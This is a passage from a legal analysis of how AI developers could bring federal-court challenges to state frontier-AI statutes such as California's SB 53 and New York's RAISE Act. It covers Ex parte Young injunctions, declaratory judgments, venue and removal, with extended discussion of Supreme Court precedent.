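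The justices cited *Ex parte Young*, *Smith v. Kansas City Title* and, perhaps surprisingly, *Mottley* in support, so they evidently saw no conflict between the well-pleaded complaint rule and an injunction suit based on preemption. They also listed earlier preemption disputes the Court had decided in a similar posture, going back to *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941).

A developer's position is close to that of the employers in *Shaw*, who did not have to wait for New York to proceed against them and then plead ERISA as a defence.

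### A weak claim can still get into court

In *Verizon Maryland Inc. v. Public Service Commission of Maryland* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong a preemption argument must be before a federal court can hear it. Verizon had agreed to pay a competitor for carrying local calls made by Verizon's customers. It decided that calls to internet service providers were not local and stopped paying for them. Maryland's utility commission ordered it to pay. Verizon sued the commission and its members in federal court, arguing that the order violated the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and a ruling by the Federal Communications Commission. The trial court dismissed the suit, and the appeals court agreed.

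The justices reversed without dissent. They quoted *Shaw* and had "no doubt" that § 1331 covered the suit. Jurisdiction exists if the plaintiff would win on one reading of federal law and lose on another, unless the federal claim is wholly frivolous, or is immaterial and made solely to get into federal court.

Maryland objected that the Telecommunications Act gave Verizon no cause of action. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide the point, because a plaintiff without a valid cause of action loses, but the court still has power to hear the case. The lower court had also thought that Verizon's claim fell outside *Ex parte Young* because the commission's order probably did not conflict with federal law. That test was too demanding, since a judge deciding immunity asks only whether the complaint alleges a continuing violation of federal law and seeks relief for the future. The suit could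 proceed even though another court had already vacated the federal ruling on which Verizon partly relied.

A preemption challenge to all of SB 53 looks weak under current law, but after *Verizon Maryland* that weakness alone would not keep it out of federal court. A complaint that relied only on Executive Order 14365 might be an exception. The order does not purport to displace state law and disclaims creating enforceable rights, so a judge could reasonably find such a claim frivolous.

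The weakness matters soon afterwards. To be protected while the case continues, the developer needs a preliminary injunction, which under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires it to show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favour the order. The state can also ask the judge to dismiss the complaint by arguing that no federal law preempts the statute, even if every fact in the complaint is true. A dismissal on that ground normally ends the claim for good, while a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction leaves the developer free to try a state court.

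### A defence turned into a complaint

A natural objection is that the developer has merely rearranged the lawsuit. If the attorney general sued first, preemption would be a defence, and the case would stay in state court. When the developer sues first and makes the same argument as a plaintiff, a federal court can hear the case. That looks like the evasion the well-pleaded complaint rule exists to prevent.

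The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, once took this view of a similar suit. In *Miller-Wohl Co. v. Commissioner of Labor & Industry* (1982), an employer accused of violating state law asked for a declaration that federal law preempted that law. The court found no jurisdiction because the claim was essentially a defence to the state's case. It distinguished that ruling in *Southern Pacific Transportation Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of State of California* (1983), because the employer had sought only a declaration and *Shaw* had since made clear that jurisdiction is proper when a plaintiff asks a court to enjoin state action on preemption grounds.

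John Harrison, a law professor at the University of Virginia, accepts most of the objection's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. Harrison (2008) argues that the Minnesota suit in *Ex parte Young* sought a traditional anti-suit injunction. When courts of law and courts of equity were separate, someone who expected a suit at law could sometimes ask a court of equity to stop it, and so "present a defense in an affirmative posture". In Harrison's view, the case therefore involved no fiction and no new kind of claim. A state has no immunity against the defences of people it prosecutes, so it has none when they raise the same defences early.

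Shapiro disagrees, pointing out that a 1905 treatise on which Harrison relies heavily said courts would never enjoin criminal proceedings, yet Minnesota's acts carried prison terms. On that evidence, *Ex parte Young* did extend the older practice. James Pfander and Jacob Wentzel, in *The Common Law Origins of Ex parte Young* (2020), instead trace the suit to the common-law writs judges used to supervise officials, such as mandamus, an order to perform a public duty. They argue that the injunction took over the role of those writs during the nineteenth century. They fear that a narrow account of equity's past would undermine modern constitutional remedies, and a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, identifies Harrison's article as one of two that especially concern them.

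Developers have little at stake in this disagreement. The suits most at risk on Harrison's account would compel a state to do something, such as pay benefits. A developer that wants to stop a penalty suit is in the same position as the railroads. Shapiro's point about criminal proceedings does not apply to it because the threatened penalties are civil. The developer's suit also fits the broader history that Pfander and Wentzel give.

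The history shows that courts of equity let people sue early, but not why an early suit should count as arising under federal law when the later one would not. The best answer to this jurisdictional objection is probably that jurisdiction depends on the claim the plaintiff actually brings. The majority in *Vaden* refused to substitute a hypothetical lawsuit for the actual one. If the developer sues first, the penalty suit is hypothetical and the actual lawsuit is the developer's suit for an injunction, in which it must prove preemption to win.

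The choice of court still depends partly on who sues first, which a critic can fairly call arbitrary. But the critic would have to persuade the Supreme Court to abandon *Shaw* and a long line of similar cases, because a trial judge cannot.

### Where the right to sue comes from

A developer that sues to block a state law needs a cause of action, although Dow (2012) points out in *The Unambiguous Supremacy Clause* that one raising preemption as a defence does not. For decades, courts often did not ask where the plaintiff's cause of action came from. For example, when a trade group challenged a Massachusetts law on business with Burma in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Dow found that neither the justices nor the state had questioned the group's right to sue. Some lower courts held that the Supremacy Clause itself supplied the right.

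The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that idea in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center, Inc.* (2015). Idaho paid companies to provide in-home care to disabled people under Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme. The companies said the rates were lower than Medicaid law required and sued two state officials for an order raising them. They won in the lower courts, and the Ninth Circuit held that the Supremacy Clause gave them a right to sue.

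The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Supremacy Clause determines which law courts apply when state and federal law conflict, but does not specify who may sue. If it guaranteed private parties a right to sue, Congress could never leave enforcement of a federal statute to federal officials alone. He attributed the suits that courts had allowed since *Ex parte Young* to a "judge-made remedy" that courts of equity had developed over a long history.

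Congress can take such a remedy away, and the U.S. Supreme Court found that it had done so in the Medicaid case. The majority relied on the combination of two features of the statute. Congress had provided one remedy for a state's failure to comply, the withholding of money by the federal health secretary, and had written a standard too vague for judges to apply, requiring payments consistent with "efficiency, economy, and quality of care". The dissenters agreed that the Supremacy Clause creates no cause of action and that Congress can displace the equitable one. They disagreed only about whether it had done so in this statute.

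*Armstrong* does not bar AI developers from suing in federal court. The Idaho companies wanted higher payments from the state, whereas a developer would be asking the court to block state regulation. The majority expressly reaffirmed that a court may enjoin state regulation when someone shows that federal law makes them immune from it. But if Congress prohibited states from imposing "undue burdens" on AI development and gave a federal agency the sole power to decide which state laws did so, a state would have a good argument under *Armstrong* that developers could not enforce the ban themselves.

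Congress has restricted these injunctions before. Shapiro lists federal statutes that forbid injunctions against state taxes, and some against state orders setting rates, if the state courts offer a "plain, speedy, and efficient remedy". The tax statute might matter in New York and Illinois, which make large developers pay a share of the cost of running the states' schemes. A state could argue that those payments are taxes. Courts usually distinguish taxes from fees that only cover the cost of regulating the payer, so the argument would probably fail, but a developer can expect to face it.

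### How secure is the judge-made remedy?

Michael Dorf, a constitutional scholar, thinks the remedy described in *Armstrong* is really federal common law, meaning federal law that judges make without a statute. Dorf on Law's *The Supremacy Clause and Federal Common Law* (2015) notes that the Court avoided the term. Under that label, the suit would easily satisfy the Holmes test, because federal law would create the cause of action as well as supply the preemption argument. But federal jurisdiction probably does not depend on the label. Shapiro finds persuasive evidence that, before and at the time of *Ex parte Young*, courts accepted cases whose state-law claims merely contained a federal ingredient. On that view, federal jurisdiction would exist whichever law created the right to sue.

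Oldham, Steene and Tienken (2026) argue in *The Ex Parte Young Cause of Action* that courts at the time of the Founding would not have recognised this remedy and that it grew gradually out of equity practice. They also think it fits poorly with modern doctrine, because courts now distrust causes of action that no statute creates. For instance, courts normally refuse to let people sue for damages over constitutional violations unless Congress has authorised it. They have been far more willing to allow injunctions, a practice that Preis supports in *In Defense of Implied Injunctive Relief in Constitutional Cases*.

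Oldham and colleagues do not promise firm answers, but their evidence could matter because the Supreme Court has begun to judge injunctions by early practice. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Court relied on Founding-era equity practice to hold that federal courts probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A state could use the same method to challenge *Ex parte Young* suits altogether.

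Such an attack would probably fail. Harrison (2022), in *Federal Judicial Power and Federal Equity Without Federal Equity Powers*, argues that the Constitution does not adopt the principles of equity, so Founding-era practice does not bind courts today, and that equity is ordinary law that judges may develop in modest steps and Congress may change. If he is right, the remedy is not illegitimate merely because it developed after the Founding. Congress has also had more than a century to abolish the *Ex parte Young* suit and has only cut back parts of it. In any case, a trial judge in California, New York or Illinois would have to follow *Shaw* and *Armstrong*.

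### When a statute supplies the cause of action

A developer that can use a statutory cause of action avoids this debate. The main candidate is 42 U.S.C. § 1983, which allows suits against people who, acting under state law, deprive someone of "rights, privileges, or immunities secured by the Constitution and laws".

First Amendment claims fit easily under § 1983. The amendment protects companies as well as individuals against compelled speech, and it binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. A developer could therefore sue the attorney general over the duty to publish a catastrophic-risk framework.

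Only some preemption claims can be brought under § 1983. The leading case is *Golden State Transit Corp. v. City of Los Angeles* (1989). The city had refused to renew a taxi company's franchise unless the company settled a strike by a set date. The Supreme Court had already held that federal labour law preempted this condition, and the company wanted damages. The Court allowed it to sue under § 1983 because labour law gave the company a right to bargain and hold out against its workers without interference from the city. But the Court warned that preemption does not always produce a right enforceable under § 1983, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to rights created by federal law but does not itself create any.

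A developer must therefore find a right in the federal statute that it says preempts state law. If Congress provided that a developer holding a federal safety certificate "may deploy the certified model free of state restrictions", that would look like a right belonging to the developer, as in *Golden State*. A clause providing only that a federal incident-reporting rule "supersedes inconsistent state requirements" would much less clearly create one. The developer could cite *Murphy*, where the Court described preemption as working through the rights and restrictions that Congress gives to private parties. The state could cite *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) and *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), where the Court held that Congress must create an individual right in unmistakable terms before anyone can enforce it under § 1983. Both cases concerned conditions on federal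 funding, so a court might be somewhat less strict about a statute that regulates companies directly.

The choice also affects attorney's fees. A plaintiff who wins under § 1983 can usually recover them, and one who wins only in equity usually cannot. Under *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), a preliminary injunction does not count as winning if the case becomes moot before a final judgment. A state that repealed its statute after a preliminary injunction, mooting the case, would therefore owe no fees.

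### What the complaint must contain

The defendant must be an official, because the state itself is immune. The airlines in *Shaw* also sued state agencies, but a developer should not, because the Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) that the Eleventh Amendment protects a state's agencies whatever relief the plaintiff wants.

The official must also have "some connection" with enforcing the statute. Young qualified because his general duties included enforcing state law, although the freight act did not mention him. The Court contrasted an earlier case about bridge tolls, in which the officials sued had no such connection because only the people who paid the tolls could collect the penalties. Under SB 53, the attorney general is the clear defendant, since only that office can sue for penalties. In New York and Illinois, the developer should also sue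 the heads of the agencies that can impose the $1,000 daily fines, because an injunction against the attorney general alone may leave the agencies free to act.

An *Ex parte Young* suit does little to block employees' retaliation claims, because no state official brings them. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let abortion providers sue Texas's attorney general, judges or court clerks over a law that private citizens enforced through civil suits. A developer that expects a former engineer to sue under SB 53 will probably have to wait for the suit and raise preemption as a defence.

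Next, the complaint must identify the federal law and the particular state duties it preempts. If federal secrecy law forbids a developer to report one theft of model weights, that might justify an injunction covering that report, but not one against the whole statute. The claim must also rest on federal law alone, because under *Pennhurst* a federal court cannot order state officials to obey their own state's law. A developer that accused the attorney general of ignoring SB 53's preemption clause would be making a state-law claim, so it should rely directly on the federal law that preempts the state duty.

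The complaint must then show a threat of enforcement. The Minnesota shareholders alleged that Young had threatened to sue and would do so if the railroads disobeyed. A developer should describe its models and revenue, the duty it does not intend to perform, and any warning letter, investigation or public statement by the attorney general. Ripeness, the rule against deciding disputes too early, governs how definite the threat must be. The threat also limits the scope of the injunction. In *Morales* the Supreme Court cut back an injunction that covered airline rates, routes and services generally, because the attorneys general had threatened to act only on fare advertising.

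Finally, the developer must ask for prospective relief, which means an order against future enforcement, usually with a declaration that the statute is invalid. It cannot recover penalties already paid, because *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974) bars federal courts from ordering payments out of a state's treasury for past wrongs. It also cannot seek an order against the state court itself, which the majority in *Ex parte Young* thought would violate "the whole scheme of our Government". The same majority said that a federal court cannot interfere with a case already pending in a state court, so a developer that waits for the attorney general to file may lose its chance to get a federal injunction.

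A developer that wins a preliminary injunction still takes a risk if it violates the statute while the injunction is in force. If a higher court later upholds the statute, the attorney general might seek penalties for those violations. In separate opinions in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice Stevens thought that a state could do this and Justice Marshall thought that it generally could not. The Court has not settled the point. After *CASA*, the injunction would also protect only the developer that sued. A rival would need to bring its own suit or rely on one brought by its trade association.

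### Choosing the federal court

The federal venue statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1391, lets a plaintiff sue where any defendant resides, if all the defendants reside in the same state, or where a substantial part of the events behind the claim took place. Courts generally treat a state official as residing where the official works. That points to the state capitals, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield, though attorneys general also have offices in larger cities. A company in San Francisco could file in the Northern District of California by arguing that the burden of complying with SB 53 falls there. In *Shaw*, the airlines and Metropolitan Life sued in New York's Southern District, while Burroughs sued in the Western District.

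| Frontier statute | Officials to name | Federal trial courts | Federal appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Northern, Eastern, Central and Southern Districts of California | Ninth Circuit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general; superintendent of financial services for the daily fines | Northern, Southern, Eastern and Western Districts of New York | Second Circuit |
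| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Attorney general; director of the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security for the daily fines | Northern, Central and Southern Districts of Illinois | Seventh Circuit |

A developer based in Texas might prefer to sue all three attorneys general at home, but it would first have to show that a Texas court had power over officials who work elsewhere. In *Defense Distributed v. Grewal* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, allowed a suit there against New Jersey's attorney general, who had sent a Texas company a letter demanding that it stop publishing files for making guns. If an attorney general had only enforced a state's law within that state, that would probably not be enough. A developer that objects to all three statutes would therefore probably have to file three suits, and a ruling by one circuit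 would not bind the other two.

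## When the developer asks only for a declaration

Instead of seeking an injunction against an attorney general, a developer can ask for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to do anything. This request raises a harder question of jurisdiction than one for an injunction, because almost anyone who expects to be sued can rewrite a defence as a request for a declaration. The railroad in *Mottley*, for instance, might have sued the couple first and asked a court to declare that the Hepburn Act excused it from renewing their passes.

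### A new remedy but no new jurisdiction

The Declaratory Judgment Act of 1934, now 28 U.S.C. § 2201, lets a federal court declare the parties' rights "in a case of actual controversy within its jurisdiction", whether or not the plaintiff could also get another remedy. Before the Act, a federal court would hear a contract dispute only if the plaintiff sought an immediately enforceable remedy, such as money or an injunction. The Act removed that condition, but the words "within its jurisdiction" imply that the court's power over the case must come from another statute, such as § 1331.

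The Supreme Court adopted that reading in *Skelly Oil Co. v. Phillips Petroleum Co.* (1950). Skelly had agreed to sell natural gas to Phillips, which planned to resell it to a pipeline company. The pipeline company needed a certificate from the Federal Power Commission, and Skelly could end the contract any time after 1 December 1946 if the commission had not issued one. On 30 November the commission told the pipeline company it would issue a conditional certificate, but it did not publish the order until 2 December. By then Skelly had given notice that it was ending the contract. Phillips asked a federal court to declare the contract still in force.

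To test jurisdiction, the Court considered the ordinary suit that Phillips would have brought if it had not asked for a declaration, which was a suit against Skelly Oil for breach of contract. Lawyers call such a suit coercive because it seeks an order or an award of money. The Court applied this test even though the dispute was about when a federal agency had issued a certificate, which sounds like a federal question.

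The Court then applied the well-pleaded complaint rule to that imagined suit. Phillips would have had to prove the contract and Skelly Oil's refusal to deliver gas. Skelly Oil would have relied on its notice in defence, and Phillips would have replied that the certificate came in time. The federal issue would have arisen only in Phillips's reply to a defence, like the Mottleys' Fifth Amendment argument, so there was no federal-question jurisdiction.

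The idea that the Act left jurisdiction unchanged needs some qualification. Before the Act, a manufacturer accused of infringing a patent had to wait for the patent owner to sue. Now it can sue first in federal court for a declaration that the patent is invalid, because the owner's infringement suit would be a federal case. *Another Look at Skelly Oil and Franchise Tax Board* (2016) raises the possibility that letting the natural defendant sue is a jurisdictional "enlargement", depending on how one defines the term. But federal courts could already hear that dispute when the owner sued, and the Act changed only who could start it.

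### California's claim for $380.56

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Franchise Tax Board of California v. Construction Laborers Vacation Trust* (1983), a state agency wanted a declaration. Building workers in southern California typically had several employers in a year, so the employers paid part of their wages into a trust, which gave each worker a yearly vacation payment. In 1977 and 1978 the state's income-tax agency, the Franchise Tax Board, told the trust to hand over about $380 that three workers owed in tax. The trust asked the U.S. Department of Labor whether it could do so under ERISA, the federal benefits statute at issue in *Shaw*. In January 1980 the department answered that ERISA preempted such levies. The trust refused to pay, and in June the agency sued it in state court.

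The agency made two claims, both under California law. It demanded $380.56 plus interest, relying on a statute that makes anyone who ignores a tax levy personally liable for the money. It also asked for a declaration that the trust had to honour all future levies, and explained in the complaint that the trust believed ERISA preempted them.

The trust removed the case to federal court. The trial judge refused to send it back and ruled for the state on preemption. The Ninth Circuit then ruled for the trust. The Supreme Court unanimously set those rulings aside and ordered the case back to state court, without deciding whether ERISA preempted the levies.

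A defendant can remove a case like this only if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court, so at least one of the agency's claims had to arise under federal law. The claim for money did not. To win it, the agency had to prove the workers' debts, its notices to the trust and the trust's failure to pay. ERISA was a defence, which did not make the claim federal even though it was the only issue the parties disputed.

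The request for a declaration was harder because the federal question did belong in the complaint. California's declaratory-judgment statute requires the plaintiff to show an actual controversy, and the only controversy was about ERISA. If the Court had applied the well-pleaded complaint rule to that claim as it stood, the case could have stayed in federal court.

The justices turned to *Skelly Oil* instead. That case concerned only the federal Act, and California had passed its own declaratory-judgment statute 13 years before Congress did. But if *Skelly Oil* did not cover state statutes, a plaintiff who could not get into federal court by requesting a declaration under the federal Act could get in by requesting one under state law. To prevent this, the Court extended the rule to state statutes.

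### A state that wants its law declared valid

The Court still had to decide whether the agency could have sought a federal declaration, and *Skelly Oil* did not clearly settle the question. The agency's own coercive suit was the tax claim, which arose under state law. But the trustees also had a coercive suit, since ERISA expressly lets them seek an injunction. If a manufacturer can sue in federal court because the patent owner has a federal claim against it, California could argue that the trustees' federal claim against California should let it do the same.

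The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument mainly on practical grounds. A state can enforce its own laws in its own courts, and it loses little if those courts also decide whether federal law preempts those laws. Congress had opened the federal courts to particular people who needed ERISA's protection, but had not required everyone who sued those people to use the federal courts. The justices were also reluctant to "snatch" a case from the state courts when the state had chosen to sue there. They attributed their decision to "perhaps more history than logic", which seems fair. The Court also rejected the trust's argument that the claims were really federal, a theory called complete preemption.

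Under that ruling, if California asked a state court to declare SB 53 valid despite a new federal law, the developer could not remove the case merely because the federal law was the only issue in dispute. The vacation trust did eventually get a federal ruling on the levies, but lost when Judge Kennedy of the Ninth Circuit reversed a declaratory judgment that ERISA preempted the levy statute.

### Which lawsuit should the judge imagine?

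Suppose a developer asks a federal court only to declare that federal law preempts SB 53's incident-reporting duty. A judge following *Skelly Oil* has to imagine the coercive suit that could have been brought instead. If it is the attorney general's suit for penalties, preemption is a defence and the court has no jurisdiction. If it is the developer's own suit for an injunction, preemption is part of the developer's case and the court has jurisdiction. *Skelly Oil* does not help with the choice, because Phillips was the natural plaintiff and the Court considered only Phillips's contract suit.

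The state's best authority is *Public Service Commission of Utah v. Wycoff Co.* (1952). A company that carried films and newsreels between towns in Utah asked a federal court to declare that this was interstate commerce and to stop the state's commission from interfering. It offered no evidence that the commission had done or threatened anything. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed because no concrete dispute had developed. Justice Jackson's opinion added that even a ruling that the business was interstate commerce would not have settled what the commission could do about it.

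Jackson then added a passage that states still quote. He wrote that when someone seeks a declaration to establish a defence to a threatened state-court suit, jurisdiction depends on "the character of the threatened action, and not of the defense". If the threatened suit would arise under state law, it was "doubtful" that a federal court could hear the request. On that approach, the judge should imagine the attorney general's penalty suit and ask whether it would arise under state law. But the passage is dictum, a remark that the decision did not depend on, and Jackson said expressly that the Court did not need to settle the point.

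A year later the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Wycoff* to reverse a judgment in *Pub. Util. Comm'n v. United Air Lines*, a dispute over whether California or the federal government controlled an airline's rates. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the case especially suited to a declaration. The majority explained its decision in one sentence and did not specify which part of *Wycoff* it was applying, so the case adds little to the dictum.

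The developer's best authorities are *Franchise Tax Board* and *Shaw*, both decided on 24 June 1983. In a footnote to *Franchise Tax Board*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that some courts had let people subject to federal regulation sue to block conflicting state rules, and that a declaratory suit by the same person "does not necessarily run afoul" of *Skelly Oil*. One of its examples was *Lake Carriers' Association v. MacMullan* (1972), in which shipowners challenged Michigan's rules on sewage from vessels. In another footnote, the Court recognised that businesses caught between state and federal rules have a clear interest in learning which ones bind them, especially if they risk liability in the meantime. The companies in *Shaw* had asked for declarations as well as injunctions, and the Court did not object. The Court's wording in the first footnote is cautious, but it is hard to reconcile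 with a rule that considers only the suit the state threatens to bring.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Mirowski Family Ventures, LLC* (2014) gives the state a better argument than it may first appear to. Medtronic paid royalties to use Mirowski's patents on heart devices. When Mirowski claimed that seven new products infringed the patents, Medtronic put the disputed royalties into an escrow account and sought a declaration that the products did not infringe. An outside party argued that the suit Mirowski would otherwise have brought was for breach of the licence, a state-law matter. The Court disagreed, because if Medtronic had acted on its own view of its rights and stopped paying without going to court, Mirowski could have ended the licence and sued for infringement, which is a federal claim.

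Under the same method, a developer subject to SB 53 would act on its belief by not filing an incident report. The attorney general would then sue for a penalty under state law, and there would be no federal jurisdiction. The developer can reply that the Court said only that judges "often look" to the threatened suit. Medtronic also had no coercive federal claim of its own for a judge to consider instead, whereas a developer facing enforcement can seek an injunction. The developer's position seems the better one, but the Court has not squarely adopted it.

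### What the courts of appeals have done

In disputes between private parties, the appeals courts mostly look at the suit the declaratory defendant could have filed. In *Household Bank v. JFS Group* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit joined seven other circuits in holding that a federal court has jurisdiction if that defendant could bring a coercive suit arising under federal law. This would not help a developer, because the attorney general's claim under SB 53 arises under state law.

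Appeals courts generally follow *Shaw* on preemption claims against state officials when the plaintiff seeks an injunction as well as a declaration. The First Circuit did so in *Local Union No. 12004 v. Massachusetts* (2004), where a union argued that federal labour law preempted a state agency's discrimination proceedings. Dow likewise found that courts had long accepted jurisdiction over preemption claims. Far fewer authorities address a request for a declaration alone, and some from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, are unfavourable. The employer that lost *Miller-Wohl* had asked only for a declaration, and the Ninth Circuit later distinguished the case partly for that reason. A developer could argue that *Miller-Wohl*, decided in 1982, did not survive the two Supreme Court decisions of the following year, but relying on that argument would be an unnecessary risk.

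A federal court may lack jurisdiction even when the complaint asks for an injunction. In *Fleet Bank v. Burke* (1998), a bank sued Connecticut's banking commissioner, arguing that state law did not forbid its cash-machine fees and that, if it did, federal law preempted it. Judge Newman of the Second Circuit observed that no court seemed to have explicitly considered a complaint combining these two arguments. The panel found no jurisdiction, although the bank wanted both an injunction and a declaration, because the dispute began with the meaning of a state statute. The Second Circuit also covers New York, so a developer challenging that state's RAISE Act should not open its complaint by arguing that the act does not cover its models.

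### Suing while obeying the law

A developer may prefer to comply with SB 53 until it has a ruling, and the state may then object that there is no live dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *MedImmune, Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (2007) largely defeats that objection. Genentech told MedImmune that its patent covered Synagis, a drug that brought in more than 80 per cent of MedImmune's sales revenue. MedImmune thought the patent was invalid but paid royalties under protest, because losing an infringement suit could have led to triple damages and an order to stop selling the drug. The lower courts held that there was no live dispute while MedImmune kept paying.

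The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Article III requires a real dispute of "sufficient immediacy and reality", but MedImmune did not have to break its contract to create one, because the threat had coerced it into paying. Justice Scalia took the principle from cases about government threats, including *Ex parte Young*, in which the plaintiffs did not have to "bet the farm" by breaking the law first. So a developer could file its incident reports under protest while it sued. It would still need evidence that the attorney general would act if it stopped filing. The film carrier in *Wycoff* lacked comparable evidence.

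*MedImmune* does not settle which suit the judge should imagine, because Article III and § 1331 are separate requirements and a real dispute can still arise under state law. The U.S. Supreme Court also stressed that under the Act a court "may" issue a declaration, so a judge with jurisdiction can still decline to issue one.

### Asking for both remedies

A developer challenging SB 53 should ask for an injunction and a declaration in the same complaint. It might ask the judge to bar the attorney general from seeking penalties from it over incident reports, and to declare that federal law preempts the reporting duty. The court then has a coercive claim that depends on preemption, so it does not need to imagine a hypothetical one. The injunction claim also rests on the judge-made remedy that the Supreme Court recognised in *Armstrong*, which helps because the Declaratory Judgment Act does not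 supply a cause of action.

A developer that asks only for a declaration does not have to prove irreparable harm, and an attorney general may find a declaration easier to accept than an order backed by the threat of contempt. If the state ignores the declaration, the developer can return to court for further relief under 28 U.S.C. § 2202. But a developer that also asks for an injunction keeps these advantages, since a judge who thinks an injunction unnecessary can still grant the declaration. The developer also needs the injunction claim if it wants protection during the case, because courts issue declarations only at the end.

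A request for a declaration, like one for an injunction, should name the federal statute and the state duty it preempts. A ruling that "frontier AI is a matter of national policy" would raise Justice Jackson's question.

A developer that has sued only for a declaration can usually amend its complaint to add a request for an injunction. It should do so early, because an appeals court could otherwise throw out a judgment the developer has won, as the Supreme Court did in *Mottley*.

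## When the state sues first and the developer tries to remove

If the attorney general files a penalty suit before the developer has sued, the developer becomes a defendant in state court. It can still try to get its preemption argument before a federal judge by removing the case (transferring it to the local federal court). It can do this without permission by filing a notice. After the case moves, the federal judge decides whether to keep it or remand it (send it back to state court).

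If a developer relies on preemption alone to remove a state's suit, the federal court will almost certainly remand it to state court. A few exceptions let defendants remove suits that states bring under their own laws. The one most likely to cover an AI developer is for companies that work for the federal government. Oil companies have tried these exceptions for years in climate suits brought by states and cities, and every federal appeals court to rule has sent the cases back to state court.

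### Moving the case and sending it back

Under section 1441 of Title 28 of the US Code, a defendant can remove a case only if the plaintiff could have originally filed it in federal court, and one claim that meets this test is enough. The case goes to the federal district that covers the state court, so the developer cannot choose its federal court. A suit filed in San Francisco goes to the Northern District of California, and one filed in Sacramento goes to the Eastern District.

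Under § 1446, the developer has 30 days from the day the state formally serves the complaint to file a notice explaining why the federal court has jurisdiction, attaching the papers it has received. In *Murphy Brothers v. Michetti Pipe Stringing* (1999), where the plaintiff had faxed a copy of the complaint, the Supreme Court held that an informal copy does not start the 30-day period. If the state has sued several companies together, all those it has served must normally consent to removal. After filing the notice, the developer notifies the attorney general and the state court, which must stop work on the case unless the federal judge remands it.

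Under § 1447, the state has 30 days from the notice of removal to object to a procedural mistake, such as a missed deadline. It can object to a lack of jurisdiction at any time before final judgment, and the judge must remand on that ground even if nobody objects. The developer must prove that the federal court has jurisdiction. Judges resolve doubts against removal out of regard for the independence of state governments, as the Second Circuit explained in *Connecticut ex rel. Tong v. Exxon Mobil Corp.* (2023).

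The SB 53 penalty suit described earlier shows how the deadlines work. Suppose California's attorney general serves the complaint on Monday 8 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | The state serves the complaint, and the developer's 30 days begin |
| 7 April | Last day for the developer to file its notice of removal |
| 14 April | The developer's response is due in federal court, if it removed on 7 April without having responded in state court |
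| 7 May | Last day for the state to object to procedural mistakes, if the developer removed on 7 April |
| Any time before final judgment | The judge must remand on finding no jurisdiction |

The developer should decide about removal before it argues anything in state court. If it first asks the state judge to dismiss the case on preemption grounds, a federal judge may later find that it gave up its right to remove.

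A case that a defendant could not remove at first may become removable later. If the attorney general added a claim under a federal statute and served the new complaint on 1 June, the developer would have until 1 July to remove the case. The developer could not open a new removal period by pleading preemption in its answer.

### Appeals and fees

A remand usually ends the attempt to remove, because § 1447(d) bars most appeals from remand orders. It makes exceptions for cases removed under § 1442, the federal-officer statute, or § 1443, which covers certain civil-rights cases. According to the Second Circuit, eight circuits used to review only the federal-officer part of a remand order. In *BP P.L.C. v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a defendant that invokes § 1442 can appeal the whole order, including the rejection of its other grounds for removal.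 A developer with a plausible link to federal work therefore has good reason to cite § 1442 in its notice of removal.

If the judge keeps the case, the state usually has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The developer might then win on preemption but lose the judgment years later because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, as the trust did in *Franchise Tax Board*.

If a developer removes a case without good reason, the judge can also order it to pay the state's attorney's fees. In *Martin v. Franklin Capital Corp.* (2005), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally award fees only if the defendant "lacked an objectively reasonable basis" for removal. Franklin owed no fees because it had relied on case law that courts rejected only later.

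Climate suits show how much timing matters under that standard. The federal trial judge in Connecticut's suit refused to award fees, partly because several of Exxon's arguments were new in the Second Circuit, according to the Climate Litigation Database, kept by Columbia University's Sabin Center. The database's entry for *City of Chicago v. BP p.l.c.* records that Chicago's request also failed, because Seventh Circuit precedent made the oil companies' arguments reasonable. But New York City won its fees in May 2024, according to the blog post *court remands NYC's false advertising case against oil companies to state court* (2024). By then the Second Circuit had ruled for Connecticut in a very similar case, and the judge saw no way to distinguish the two.

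An AI developer that removed on ordinary preemption alone would have a weaker argument than any of these companies, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that such a defense does not make a case removable.

### Why preemption and diversity fail

In *Caterpillar Inc. v. Williams* (1987), workers at a Caterpillar plant in San Leandro, California, said the company had promised them jobs elsewhere if the plant closed. When it closed, Caterpillar laid them off, and they sued in state court for breach of contract. Caterpillar removed the case to federal court, arguing that federal labour law preempted the claims because a union agreement also covered the workers.

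The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. The workers had relied on individual promises rather than the union agreement, and they were entitled to sue under state law alone. The Court held that a defendant cannot remove a case because of a preemption defence, even if both sides agree that it is "the only question truly at issue". Section 1441 allows removal only if the plaintiff could have filed the case in federal court, and the well-pleaded complaint rule would have prevented that here.

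A developer based outside California might try diversity jurisdiction instead, but a state is not a citizen of any state. The developer could argue that the attorney general is really suing for California's residents, who are citizens. That argument is plausible when a state sues to recover consumers' losses, but SB 53's penalties do not compensate anyone.

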